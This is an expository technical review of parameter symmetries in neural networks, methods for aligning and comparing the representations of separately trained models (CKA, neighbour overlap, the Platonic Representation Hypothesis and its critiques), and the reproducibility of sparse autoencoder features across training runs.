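Rotations by 45 degrees are not in the group for ReLU. ReLU turns the input (0, −1) into (0, 0), and any matrix B leaves that at zero. If we rotate the input first, it becomes (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0), so no B can make the two results agree. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the group for ReLU consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself. The neuron axes are therefore special for ReLU even before training.

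An activation function need not have this property. For example,

σ(x) = tanh(‖x‖)·x/‖x‖

changes the length of x but not its direction. Rotating before or after it gives the same result, so it has no preferred axes.

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether trained image networks actually place features along the preferred axes by counting how many units matched a concept from a fixed list. In a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, fewer units matched as they rotated the axes away from the neurons. When they removed the ReLU at the output of each residual block and retrained, rotation no longer reduced the count. This fits the theory, but the networks without that ReLU also had far fewer matching units whichever axes were used.

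Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, ran a cleaner comparison on autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. One version applied tanh to each neuron separately, and the other used the rotation-symmetric function above, which agrees exactly with elementwise tanh along the neuron axes. Activations tended to collect in discrete clusters arranged around the axes in the elementwise version, but stayed spread out in the other. This is direct evidence that a design choice can create regular internal structure that the data do not require. It comes from small autoencoders in a single-author preprint, so its relevance to large models is uncertain.

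*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online notebook, makes an older argument against interpreting individual neurons: if a network can be rotated without changing its function, then an equivalent network exists in which no single unit represents a given concept, so finding the concept in one unit is luck. The argument is sound for the residual stream, but its premise is false in a ReLU layer.

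### Which quantities can be compared

If two networks differ only by a parameter symmetry, any difference a comparison finds between them is an arbitrary result of the random seed. A meaningful comparison has to use quantities that the symmetry does not change, and which quantities qualify depends on the part of the network being compared.

| Part of the network | Changes that preserve the function | Examples of comparable quantities |
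|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Reordering units, positive rescaling | Which inputs activate a unit; length of its incoming weights (with bias) times length of its outgoing weights |
| Queries and keys of one head | Any invertible matrix, compensated in the keys | Attention scores |
| Residual stream with root-mean-square normalisation, gains merged | One rotation shared by all layers | Lengths and angles of activation vectors |

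A unit's position in its layer can change without changing the network's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect unit 37 to have the same function in two training runs. The principal components of a ReLU layer's activations can also change without affecting behaviour, because they depend on the scale of each unit.

Two networks may also agree on some inputs and not on others, as versions of the three-neuron network with different values of c do. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives a general way to construct such networks. Given k inputs and a hidden layer with more than k units, one can change one unit in any way, then adjust the outgoing weights of k others to restore the original outputs on those inputs. For each output, this means solving k linear equations in k unknowns, which is possible whenever the activations of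 those k units on the k inputs form an invertible matrix. Networks that agree on a test set can therefore differ a lot internally.

### Lining up two networks

Reordering also explains why averaging the weights of two networks usually fails. The average of the two-unit network and its reordered copy has incoming weights (0, 0), so it outputs zero for every input, even though both networks compute the same function. If we first put the units in the same order, the average is the original network.

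In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that something similar holds for separately trained networks. Most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), they proposed, can be reordered so that the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)), with λ between 0 and 1

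Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with three ways of finding the reordering. The first matches units with similar activations on the training data. The second uses only the weights, choosing the reordering of network B that maximises the dot product of its weights with those of network A. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable for deeper networks, so the algorithm improves the reordering one layer at a time, which takes seconds to a few minutes. The third searches for the reordering that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It worked best but required much more computation.

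All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a barrier remained between standard ResNets but fell to zero when the layers were several times wider. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, reordering lowered the barrier by 67%. A remaining barrier does not refute the conjecture, because there are far too many reorderings to test and an untested one might remove it.

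Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. Training did not produce these solutions, so the success with trained networks must depend partly on SGD as well as on the architecture.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that earlier evidence supports only aligning networks in pairs. With networks A, B and C, the reordering of B's units that aligns it with A may differ from the one that aligns it with C. A stronger claim is that each network has one ordering that aligns it with all the others. Barriers among three networks shrank as width grew, which suggests that the stronger claim may hold for very wide networks. The paper also found that a single reordering could align two training runs at every step, so any correspondence between their units may be stable across training.

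To merge many networks, Ainsworth and colleagues proposed aligning each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that the average of unaligned networks can be a poor network, and proposes instead merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on.

A low barrier also does not show that the units match one to one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this more directly by joining the early layers of one small image network to the late layers of another trained from a different seed. When the connecting layer could be any linear map, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals, which averaged 91.3%. When it could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much of the difference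 between seeds but leave a substantial part unexplained.

### A quantity that training conserves

Rescaling also constrains the path of training. Let w be the incoming weights of a ReLU unit, including its bias, and v its outgoing weights. Since rescaling does not change the output,

L(cw, v/c) = L(w, v) for every c > 0

Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

w·g_w − v·g_v = 0

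where g_w and g_v are the gradients of the loss with respect to w and v. Now suppose that training follows gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which w changes at the rate −g_w and v at the rate −g_v. Then

d/dt (‖w‖² − ‖v‖²) = −2w·g_w + 2v·g_v = 0

The difference between the squared lengths keeps its initial value throughout training. For the first unit in the two-unit network, that value is 1² − 3² = −8. This resembles Noether's theorem in physics, which derives conservation laws from continuous symmetries. Reordering gives no such law, because two units cannot be swapped gradually and so there is nothing to differentiate.

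According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, researchers have used conserved quantities to prove that training converges and to link the starting weights to the solution it reaches. Gradient flow conserves ‖w‖² − ‖v‖², so two runs whose seeds give this quantity different starting values can never end with the same weights.

### What finite steps and noise do to it

Actual training takes finite steps. After one step of size η, the difference becomes

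‖w − ηg_w‖² − ‖v − ηg_v‖² = ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² + η²(‖g_w‖² − ‖g_v‖²)

because the terms proportional to η cancel. Take the first unit of the example, with w = 1 and v = 3, and train it on the input x = 1 with target 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the output is too low by 1, so g_w = −3 and g_v = −1. A step with η = 0.1 gives w = 1.3 and v = 3.1, and the difference moves from −8 to −7.92. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight and this single example, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − η²e², where e is the current error.

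The drift stops when the error reaches zero. With small random batches, the gradient from each batch is rarely zero, so the drift can continue after the average loss has levelled off. Weight decay also shrinks the imbalance. The survey cites experiments in which such imbalances decreased exponentially at large learning rates.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics I*, turn this drift into a general theory. They approximate SGD by gradient flow on a modified loss:

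F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4)·E‖∇L_B(θ)‖²

Here L_B is the loss on a random batch B and E is the average over batches. The extra term penalises large gradients. Rescaling a unit by c turns its gradients into g_w/c and c·g_v. This changes the penalty, so F no longer has the rescaling symmetry. Reordering units only reorders the entries of the gradient, so the penalty stays the same.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that any continuous symmetry F retains must preserve the length of the weight vector, while discrete symmetries such as reordering survive. They also show that at any local minimum of F with weight decay γ,

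η·E(‖g_w‖² − ‖g_v‖²) = 4γ(‖w‖² − ‖v‖²)

The incoming and outgoing gradients must balance if there is no weight decay, while the incoming and outgoing weights must balance if there is weight decay and the step size is negligible. In both cases, training replaces the weight scales set by the random seed with particular ones.

Whether the symmetry survives training depends on the optimiser. Rotating the residual stream preserves the length of the weight vector, so the symmetry can survive plain SGD. Ziyin and colleagues note that Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, would break rotational symmetries too. A network trained with Adam may therefore develop preferred axes in its residual stream, although its architecture has none.

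### Do broken symmetries explain the stages of learning?

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in a companion paper, *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*. They propose that parameter symmetries largely determine when a network learns, how complex it becomes and how its representations form. They call a weight setting symmetric if a given transformation leaves it unchanged. If the transformation swaps two units, this means the units have identical weights. Such units receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and function as a single unit. The symmetry breaks when their weights become different, and is restored if weight decay or noise makes them identical again.

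On this view, loss curves plateau because the network is stuck near a symmetric setting, and they drop suddenly when units separate. The main evidence comes from a small network trained to imitate another network. Its weights started close to zero, so all its units were nearly identical at first. The times when pairs of units separated closely matched the periods of rapid learning.

This support is weaker than it may seem, because nearly identical units cannot fit a complicated target and so have to separate when the loss falls, whatever causes the fall. A better test is to remove the symmetry. Both the companion paper and the survey cite experiments by Lim and colleagues, who built networks without the usual parameter symmetries. In these networks, the loss decreased more steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones. But networks do not follow that line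 during training, so the result is weak evidence about the timing of real plateaus.

Ziyin and colleagues also use the modified loss to explain why different networks develop similar representations. Noise and finite steps remove most of the continuous freedom in the weights, so solutions that would otherwise depend on the random seed can converge. On this basis, *Neural Thermodynamics I* claims to prove the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different AI models converge on a shared representation. It also reports that two six-layer networks, trained independently on randomly transformed images of digits, developed perfectly aligned representations at every pair of layers.

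The proof relies on the modified loss and its assumptions. This approximation keeps only the first-order effect of the step size and requires the loss to have bounded third derivatives, a condition that ReLU networks violate wherever a unit switches on or off. The balance equations apply at local minima of F, so training has to run until it reaches one. They also assume a single fixed step size for all weights, which excludes Adam.

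The predicted alignment is also stronger than that seen in ordinary networks. If every pair of layers aligned perfectly, depth would make no difference, but in the image networks that Godfrey and colleagues compared, layers at the same depth were more similar than layers at different depths. The theory plausibly explains why training reduces the influence of the random seed, but it does not yet explain how similar two realistic networks will be.

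### Symmetric data rarely add a conservation law

The conservation law for rescaling comes from the architecture. Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) prove in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* that symmetric training data generally does not produce similar laws. Such laws would constrain the weights throughout training and might explain how a network acquires a symmetry from its data.

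The exceptions are easiest to see in a small case. Let f(x) = w·x for inputs x in the plane, and suppose that every example appears in all four quarter-turned positions with the same label y. The squared error, averaged over the four copies, is

½‖w‖²‖x‖² + y²

The loss depends only on the length of w, even though the data have only four rotational symmetries. Gradient flow therefore shrinks w towards zero without turning it, so the direction of w is a new conserved quantity.

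The conservation law no longer holds if the squared error is replaced by the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), with labels of 1 and −1. The average of this loss has the same kind of quadratic term, followed by a term in (w·x)⁴. As in the random walk, quarter-turn symmetry makes the second-order term the same in every direction, but not the fourth-order term. Unlike in the random walk, the fourth-order term doesn't fade, so gradient flow can change the direction of w.

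The theorem of Gallev and colleagues covers finite groups of rotations and reflections, and losses that are a smooth function of the product of output and label, where the function's power series has infinitely many terms. The logistic loss is one example. The theorem excludes weights at which the network already has the symmetry or comes close to it in certain ways. In an architecture without built-in equivariance, random initialization almost never produces such weights. Under these conditions, training on symmetric data conserves only the quantities that training on arbitrary data would also conserve. With squared error, symmetric data can add conserved quantities in networks whose output is a linear combination of fixed features of the input, with coefficients that depend on the weights. These include linear and polynomial networks.

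The theorem is about quantities that gradient flow conserves exactly. A network can still learn to treat rotated inputs alike because doing so lowers the loss, but in the cases the theorem covers, no extra conservation law requires it to keep doing so.

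## Comparing the representations of two networks

Matching units one by one requires two networks with the same architecture, so it cannot be used to compare a vision model with a language model. Even when the architectures match, Godfrey and colleagues found that it leaves part of the difference between seeds unexplained. Researchers therefore often compare how two networks arrange the same set of items. If both place pictures of dogs near pictures of wolves and far from pictures of lorries, their representations are similar in that respect, regardless of how their individual neurons respond.

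### Two measures of similarity

Suppose we feed n inputs to two networks and record the activations of one layer in each. The activations form the rows of two matrices, X with d_x columns and Y with d_y columns, and we subtract the average from every column. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The n × n matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two similarity matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

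CKA ignores rotations, reflections and shifts of a whole layer's activations, and multiplication of all of them by the same number. It does not ignore other invertible linear maps, such as the rescaling of a single ReLU unit. Take a layer with two units whose activations are uncorrelated and equally variable, and multiply those of the first unit by 10. The CKA between the old and new activations is

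(10² + 1²) / (√2 · √(100² + 1²)) ≈ 0.71

although the network computes the same function once the next layer's weights compensate.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only each input's closest neighbours. Let S_X(i) be the k inputs nearest to input i in the first network, and S_Y(i) the k nearest in the second. Then

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |S_X(i) ∩ S_Y(i)| / k

Nearest-neighbour overlap, computed with ordinary distances, also doesn't change when a representation is rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled, or distorted in any other way that leaves each input with the same k nearest neighbours. For example, moving a tight cluster of dog pictures ten times further from the lorry pictures will generally change CKA, but the overlap stays the same as long as every picture's k nearest neighbours are in its own cluster.

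### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and larger models supposedly recover more of the reality that produces them.

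Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by measuring how much the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph overlapped between models, using 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested every model on 19 classification tasks. The models that solved more tasks had more similar neighbourhoods, while the weak models differed from one another. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because 60 of the models were ResNets trained with contrastive learning, many of them on synthetic images. Some of the differences among the weak models may reflect unusual training data.

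The more surprising evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and checked how many neighbours each image shared with its caption. The overlap rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text, but it reached only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

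They also compared a layout of colours based on how often pixel colours occur near each other in photographs with layouts based on language models' embeddings of colour words. All of these layouts resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour.

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why such different models would converge. A representation that must support more tasks has to satisfy more constraints, which leaves fewer possibilities. Larger models should also be able to get closer to the best representation, if one exists. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency strengthens with size.

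They support the hypothesis with a mathematical argument about an idealised world of discrete events. A contrastive learner in this world learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Its optimal representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

where P(a) is the overall probability of observation a, and P(a | b) is its probability near b. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. For example, if a dog lead appears in 1% of scenes but in half of the scenes near a dog, its PMI with the dog is log 50, or about 3.9. If every event has exactly one image and one description, both modalities have the same probabilities. Image learners and text learners therefore arrive at the same dot products, up to a constant.

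That condition is hard to meet, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A caption omits most of what is in a picture, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of shared information may limit the similarity between modalities, and found that longer captions increased that similarity. The argument also makes a stronger prediction than neighbour overlap can test. If the two networks' dot products differ only by the same added constant for every pair, centring removes the constant and CKA should equal 1. Yet Huh and colleagues report that CKA showed only a very weak trend in their early experiments, even within one modality. They preferred nearest neighbours partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

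Some critics accept the measured similarity but reject the philosophical interpretation of it. *Reality and Practice* points out that the mathematics concerns only relations between data points, and that the contrastive argument ends at a co-occurrence statistic of the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models of different modalities share semantic structure, but considers the Platonic reading unmotivated.

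### Similarity that comes from width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) criticizes common similarity scores, showing that they rise with the width and depth of the networks even if their representations are unrelated.

Let X and Y be independent, with uncorrelated columns of mean zero and variance 1 before centring. The matrix C = XᵀY/(n − 1) contains the covariance between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. All its entries are zero on average, but each has variance 1/(n − 1) because the sample is finite. There are d_x·d_y entries, so

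E‖C‖² = d_x·d_y/(n − 1)

This quantity grows with width, and the denominator of CKA does not fully cancel the growth. Take Gaussian activations with equal widths d. The numerator of CKA has the average value d²(n − 1). For the denominator, each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX has an average square of (n − 1)(n + 1), and each of the d(d − 1) other entries has an average square of n − 1. These add up to

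E‖XᵀX‖² = d(n − 1)(n + 1) + d(d − 1)(n − 1) = d(n − 1)(n + d)

and YᵀY gives the same value. For large n and d, we can approximate the average of the ratio by the ratio of the averages:

CKA ≈ d²(n − 1) / [d(n − 1)(n + d)] = d/(n + d)

Two random representations have a CKA of about 0.5 when the width equals the number of samples. This happens because random vectors in a very wide layer have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another, so both similarity matrices look like multiples of the identity matrix and resemble each other.

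Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If two networks' representations of the same n inputs are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has probability k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), regardless of the networks' widths.

| Width d, with n = 1,024 | CKA of independent Gaussian data | Neighbour overlap of unrelated data, k = 10 |
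|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the CKA baseline. The range of widths is still realistic, because the models Gröger and colleagues compared had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were samples.

Depth also adds bias. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so Huh and colleagues compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. A 12-layer and a 32-layer network have 384 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 384 chance scores is higher than a typical one. In simulations with random activations, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Larger language models tend to be both wider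 and deeper, so a score based on chance alone could rise with capability.

### Calibrating by shuffling

The remedy is to measure the chance level for each pair of models. Gröger and colleagues keep the images in order and shuffle the captions, which destroys any relationship between the two sets but preserves the width and shape of each representation. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model, search all layer pairs again and record the highest score, so that the shuffled data undergoes the same selection as the real data.

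Repeating this K times gives K chance scores. Together with the real score there are K + 1, and the threshold τ is the one at position (1 − α)(K + 1) from the bottom, rounded up. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st of 201. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

where s is the real score. A CKA of 0.70 becomes 0.25 if τ is 0.60, and zero if τ is 0.75.

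Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia image–caption pairs as Huh and colleagues had done. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

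After calibration, networks still resemble each other in which items are neighbours, but apparently not in how far apart those items are. A version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs showed no similarity once calibrated. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. It is weaker because identical global geometry would imply identical neighbourhoods, but networks can have the same neighbourhoods with different global geometry.

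A correlation of 0.45 is weaker evidence of a trend, but it doesn't rule one out. It's also unclear whether "local versus global" is the right way to describe the contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) observes that neighbour overlap and CKA differ both in scale and in what they compare. Neighbour overlap uses the identity of neighbours, while CKA uses numerical similarities. A measure of larger-scale structure that does not depend on exact distances would help separate the two explanations. One candidate is the overlap between minimum spanning trees, which connect all points with the shortest total length of links. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that this overlap mostly repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours. The trees share more of their other links than expected by chance, but this sharing has not been shown to increase with model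 size.

Shuffling also does not test whether two networks' representations are similar only because the inputs are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, stresses that a representation depends on the inputs as well as on the model. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will probably have nearby activations even in an untrained network. Two untrained vision networks can therefore score well above the shuffled baseline, because shuffling also destroys the similarity that comes from the pixels. Comparisons within one modality need untrained networks as a second control. The problem is less serious between images and text, since captions contain no pixels, but both representations may still reflect the topics in the chosen sample.

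### What happens with a million samples

In a sample of 1,024 items, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%. Two of these neighbours may share only a broad topic, such as birds or buildings. Experiments in 2026 enlarged the sample to a million image–text pairs, and in some tests to 15 million, to test whether vision and language models also agree on finer distinctions.

The overlap in single nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell by a factor of about 50 as the sample grew from 1,024 to a million. Within a modality, it fell by at most a factor of two. For two models from the same family, the overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for language models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for vision models. With ten neighbours and a million pairs, stronger language models no longer aligned noticeably better with vision models. Detailed captions of around 500 words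 raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the sample grew.

We should expect much of this fall when k stays fixed. Suppose that 1,000 points lie evenly along a line of length 1, and a second network shifts each by a random error of about 0.001. A point's ten nearest neighbours are within 0.005 of it, so most of them remain neighbours. With a million points on the same line, the ten nearest neighbours are within 0.000005, and the same error scatters them among thousands of other points. The overlap falls below 1%, although the second network is as accurate as before. If we increase k in proportion to the sample, to 10,000, the neighbourhood again extends to 0.005 and the overlap recovers.

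The real experiments showed the same pattern. When k was always 1% of the sample, both the overlap between vision and language models and its increase with the language model's strength remained stable as the sample grew. The overlap fell at fixed k because a larger sample revealed disagreements that 1,024 items were too sparse to show, not because the models became less similar. But a larger sample would not lower the overlap of two identical representations, and the small decline within each modality shows that the measure does not always fall sharply. Vision and language models therefore seem to share a coarse arrangement but differ in the details.

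The chance level for a single neighbour fell by a factor of nearly 1,000, so the observed overlap rose about twentyfold relative to chance. This rise does not support fine-grained convergence, because most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as two crops of the same picture.

These results change how we should read the Aristotelian hypothesis, since the original tests defined "local" as the closest 1%. They also indicate that some global similarity remains after calibration, even if its trend disappears. On another set of photographs, with detailed captions, calibrated CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its value between two vision models. A stricter measure, which compares the full ranking of pairwise distances, reached only 51–58%. The two results are compatible because CKA can be high when a few broad directions of variation agree.

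The disagreement is partly about what deserves explanation. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), which appeared before these critiques, Isola, who helped propose the hypothesis, argued that common features explain more than differences do. Efros, who had advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, considered the differences more worth studying and thought his former students were wrong. The evidence so far fits a coarse version of the hypothesis, but not convergence to one detailed geometry.

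### When symmetric inputs change the score

The biases of width and depth make unrelated representations look similar, but the opposite error also occurs. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show that symmetry in the inputs can give two networks different similarity matrices even when they encode the same information equally well.

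Let the inputs be points x on a circle of radius 1, with every direction equally likely. Four ReLU neurons encode them:

hᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x)

The weight vectors w₁ to w₄ have length 1 and point in the directions φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. The offset φ does not affect how much the network encodes. Since w₃ = −w₁ and w₄ = −w₂, h₁ − h₃ equals w₁·x and h₂ − h₄ equals w₂·x. These are the coordinates of x along two perpendicular axes, so a linear readout can recover x exactly for any φ.

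The offset does affect the similarities. For φ between 0° and 90°, the input at 0° produces the activations (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ), and the input at 90° produces (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0). Their dot product is

sin φ · cos φ

which is 0 at φ = 0° and 0.5 at φ = 45°. In the first case, the inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are all equally far apart in the network. In the second, adjacent inputs are closer together than opposite ones. For these four inputs, the CKA between the two codes is 2/√6, or about 0.82, even though both preserve the inputs perfectly. Neighbour overlap is not immune either, because the distances change.

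CKA ignores rotations of the activations. Changing φ rotates the inputs, but because of the ReLU, the resulting change in the activations is not a rotation. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the similarity matrix stays the same for all inputs exactly when an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) can undo the change. This requires the code to be equivariant, with orthogonal matrices ρ(g), and the four-neuron code does not meet this condition.

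The offset is irrelevant only for tasks that respect the symmetry. If the network has to distinguish a 6 from a 9, the absolute orientation matters, and two codes with different offsets may not be equally good.

The same freedom lets a similarity matrix drift during training. If we rotate all the encoding weights and adjust the readout, the average loss stays the same, because rotated inputs are as common as the originals. The average loss therefore doesn't pull the offset φ toward any particular value. But each random batch samples directions slightly unevenly, which pushes the weights a little one way or the other. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth continued to train small autoencoders with SGD, φ wandered and the similarity matrix changed with it. Someone comparing two checkpoints could then conclude that the network had learned something new when only φ had changed.

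More neurons reduce the effect. If each neuron responds to half of the circle and their number m is a multiple of four, the similarity of inputs 90° apart varies with φ by

(2/m)·tan(π/m)

after scaling every activation vector to length 1. This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. But the number of neurons in a layer can overstate how many directions it uses. In one experiment, noisy training gathered 15 neurons into only four directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of them. The effect also persists with many neurons if each responds to a narrower range of inputs, and symmetries with more dimensions probably require far more neurons to suppress it.

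A test with images produced the same effect without hand-picked weights. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, each on 180 rotated copies of the same handwritten Japanese character, and estimated every network's offset from its neurons' responses. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity of two images 25° apart correlated with the absolute value of the offset (0.76), but reconstruction error did not (0.03). CKA between two networks was lower the further apart their offsets were (correlation −0.91).

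It's uncertain how much this matters for large models. The similarity matrices of three standard image models also changed when Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth rotated the input images. But these models learned from photographs that are mostly upright, so their responses to rotated images may differ in ways that matter for recognition. The experiment shows that the effect can occur in such models, but it didn't measure how often the effect distorts real comparisons.

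If the symmetry is known, we can correct for it. For two networks trained on rotated images, we could rotate the inputs to one of them by every possible angle, compute CKA each time and keep the highest value. This is another search over many comparisons, so the shuffled baseline has to include the same search. If the symmetry is unknown, a low CKA between two seeds could mean either that the networks learned different things or only that they settled on different offsets.

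## Whether the same individual features reappear

Two networks can place the same items near each other without sharing any individual features. CKA and neighbour overlap compare whole layouts, so a high score doesn't show that a direction for court citations in one network, for example, has a counterpart in the other. Looking for counterparts requires a list of each network's features, which many researchers now produce with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

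An SAE also starts from random weights, so retraining it is a different test from retraining the network it analyses. Most of the evidence comes from retraining the SAE. The entries in an SAE's dictionary are called latents, and a latent may not correspond to a feature the network encodes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation vector h with d entries into a longer vector z with F entries, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

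z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each latent has a row in W_enc, which determines when the latent is active, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. For GPT-2, an early language model with d = 768, a typical dictionary has F = 16,384 latents. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises codes that are not sparse. In the original design, σ is ReLU and R(z) is the sum of the entries of z, known as the L1 penalty. The decoder columns have to stay at length 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. This is another case of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest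 to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

### Matching the latents of two runs

Latents, like hidden units, have no natural order, so a comparison has to start by pairing them up. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product. A pair normally counts as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7, meaning an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

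This is less lenient than it may sound, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size, and even the closest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given one. Real activations favour some directions over others, so the true chance level is higher.

Two pairing rules are common. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity in which no latent appears twice. Best matching pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart, even if that counterpart is already in another pair. If one dictionary contains two near-copies of a latent and the other only one, best matching gives two matches and one-to-one matching gives one. The difference matters little in practice, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and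 colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules selected almost the same latents.

Requiring two matchings to agree can have a larger effect on how many features count as shared. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

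### Retraining only the tool

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one MLP of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP of the larger Llama 3 8B, shared about 30%.

These averages combine latents that recur very reliably with others that hardly ever recur. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one of them. If every latent in the Pythia dictionary had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have no match in any of the other eight.

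Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near that average. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 8–10% reappeared in at most 5%.

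Stable latents also contribute more than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each, making the unstable sets four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Removing stable latents still damaged the reconstruction much more than removing unstable ones, which barely affected it. The same was true of GPT-2's next-word predictions when the damaged reconstruction replaced the original activations. Unstable latents also tend to respond to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" occurred in 4%, compared with 32%.

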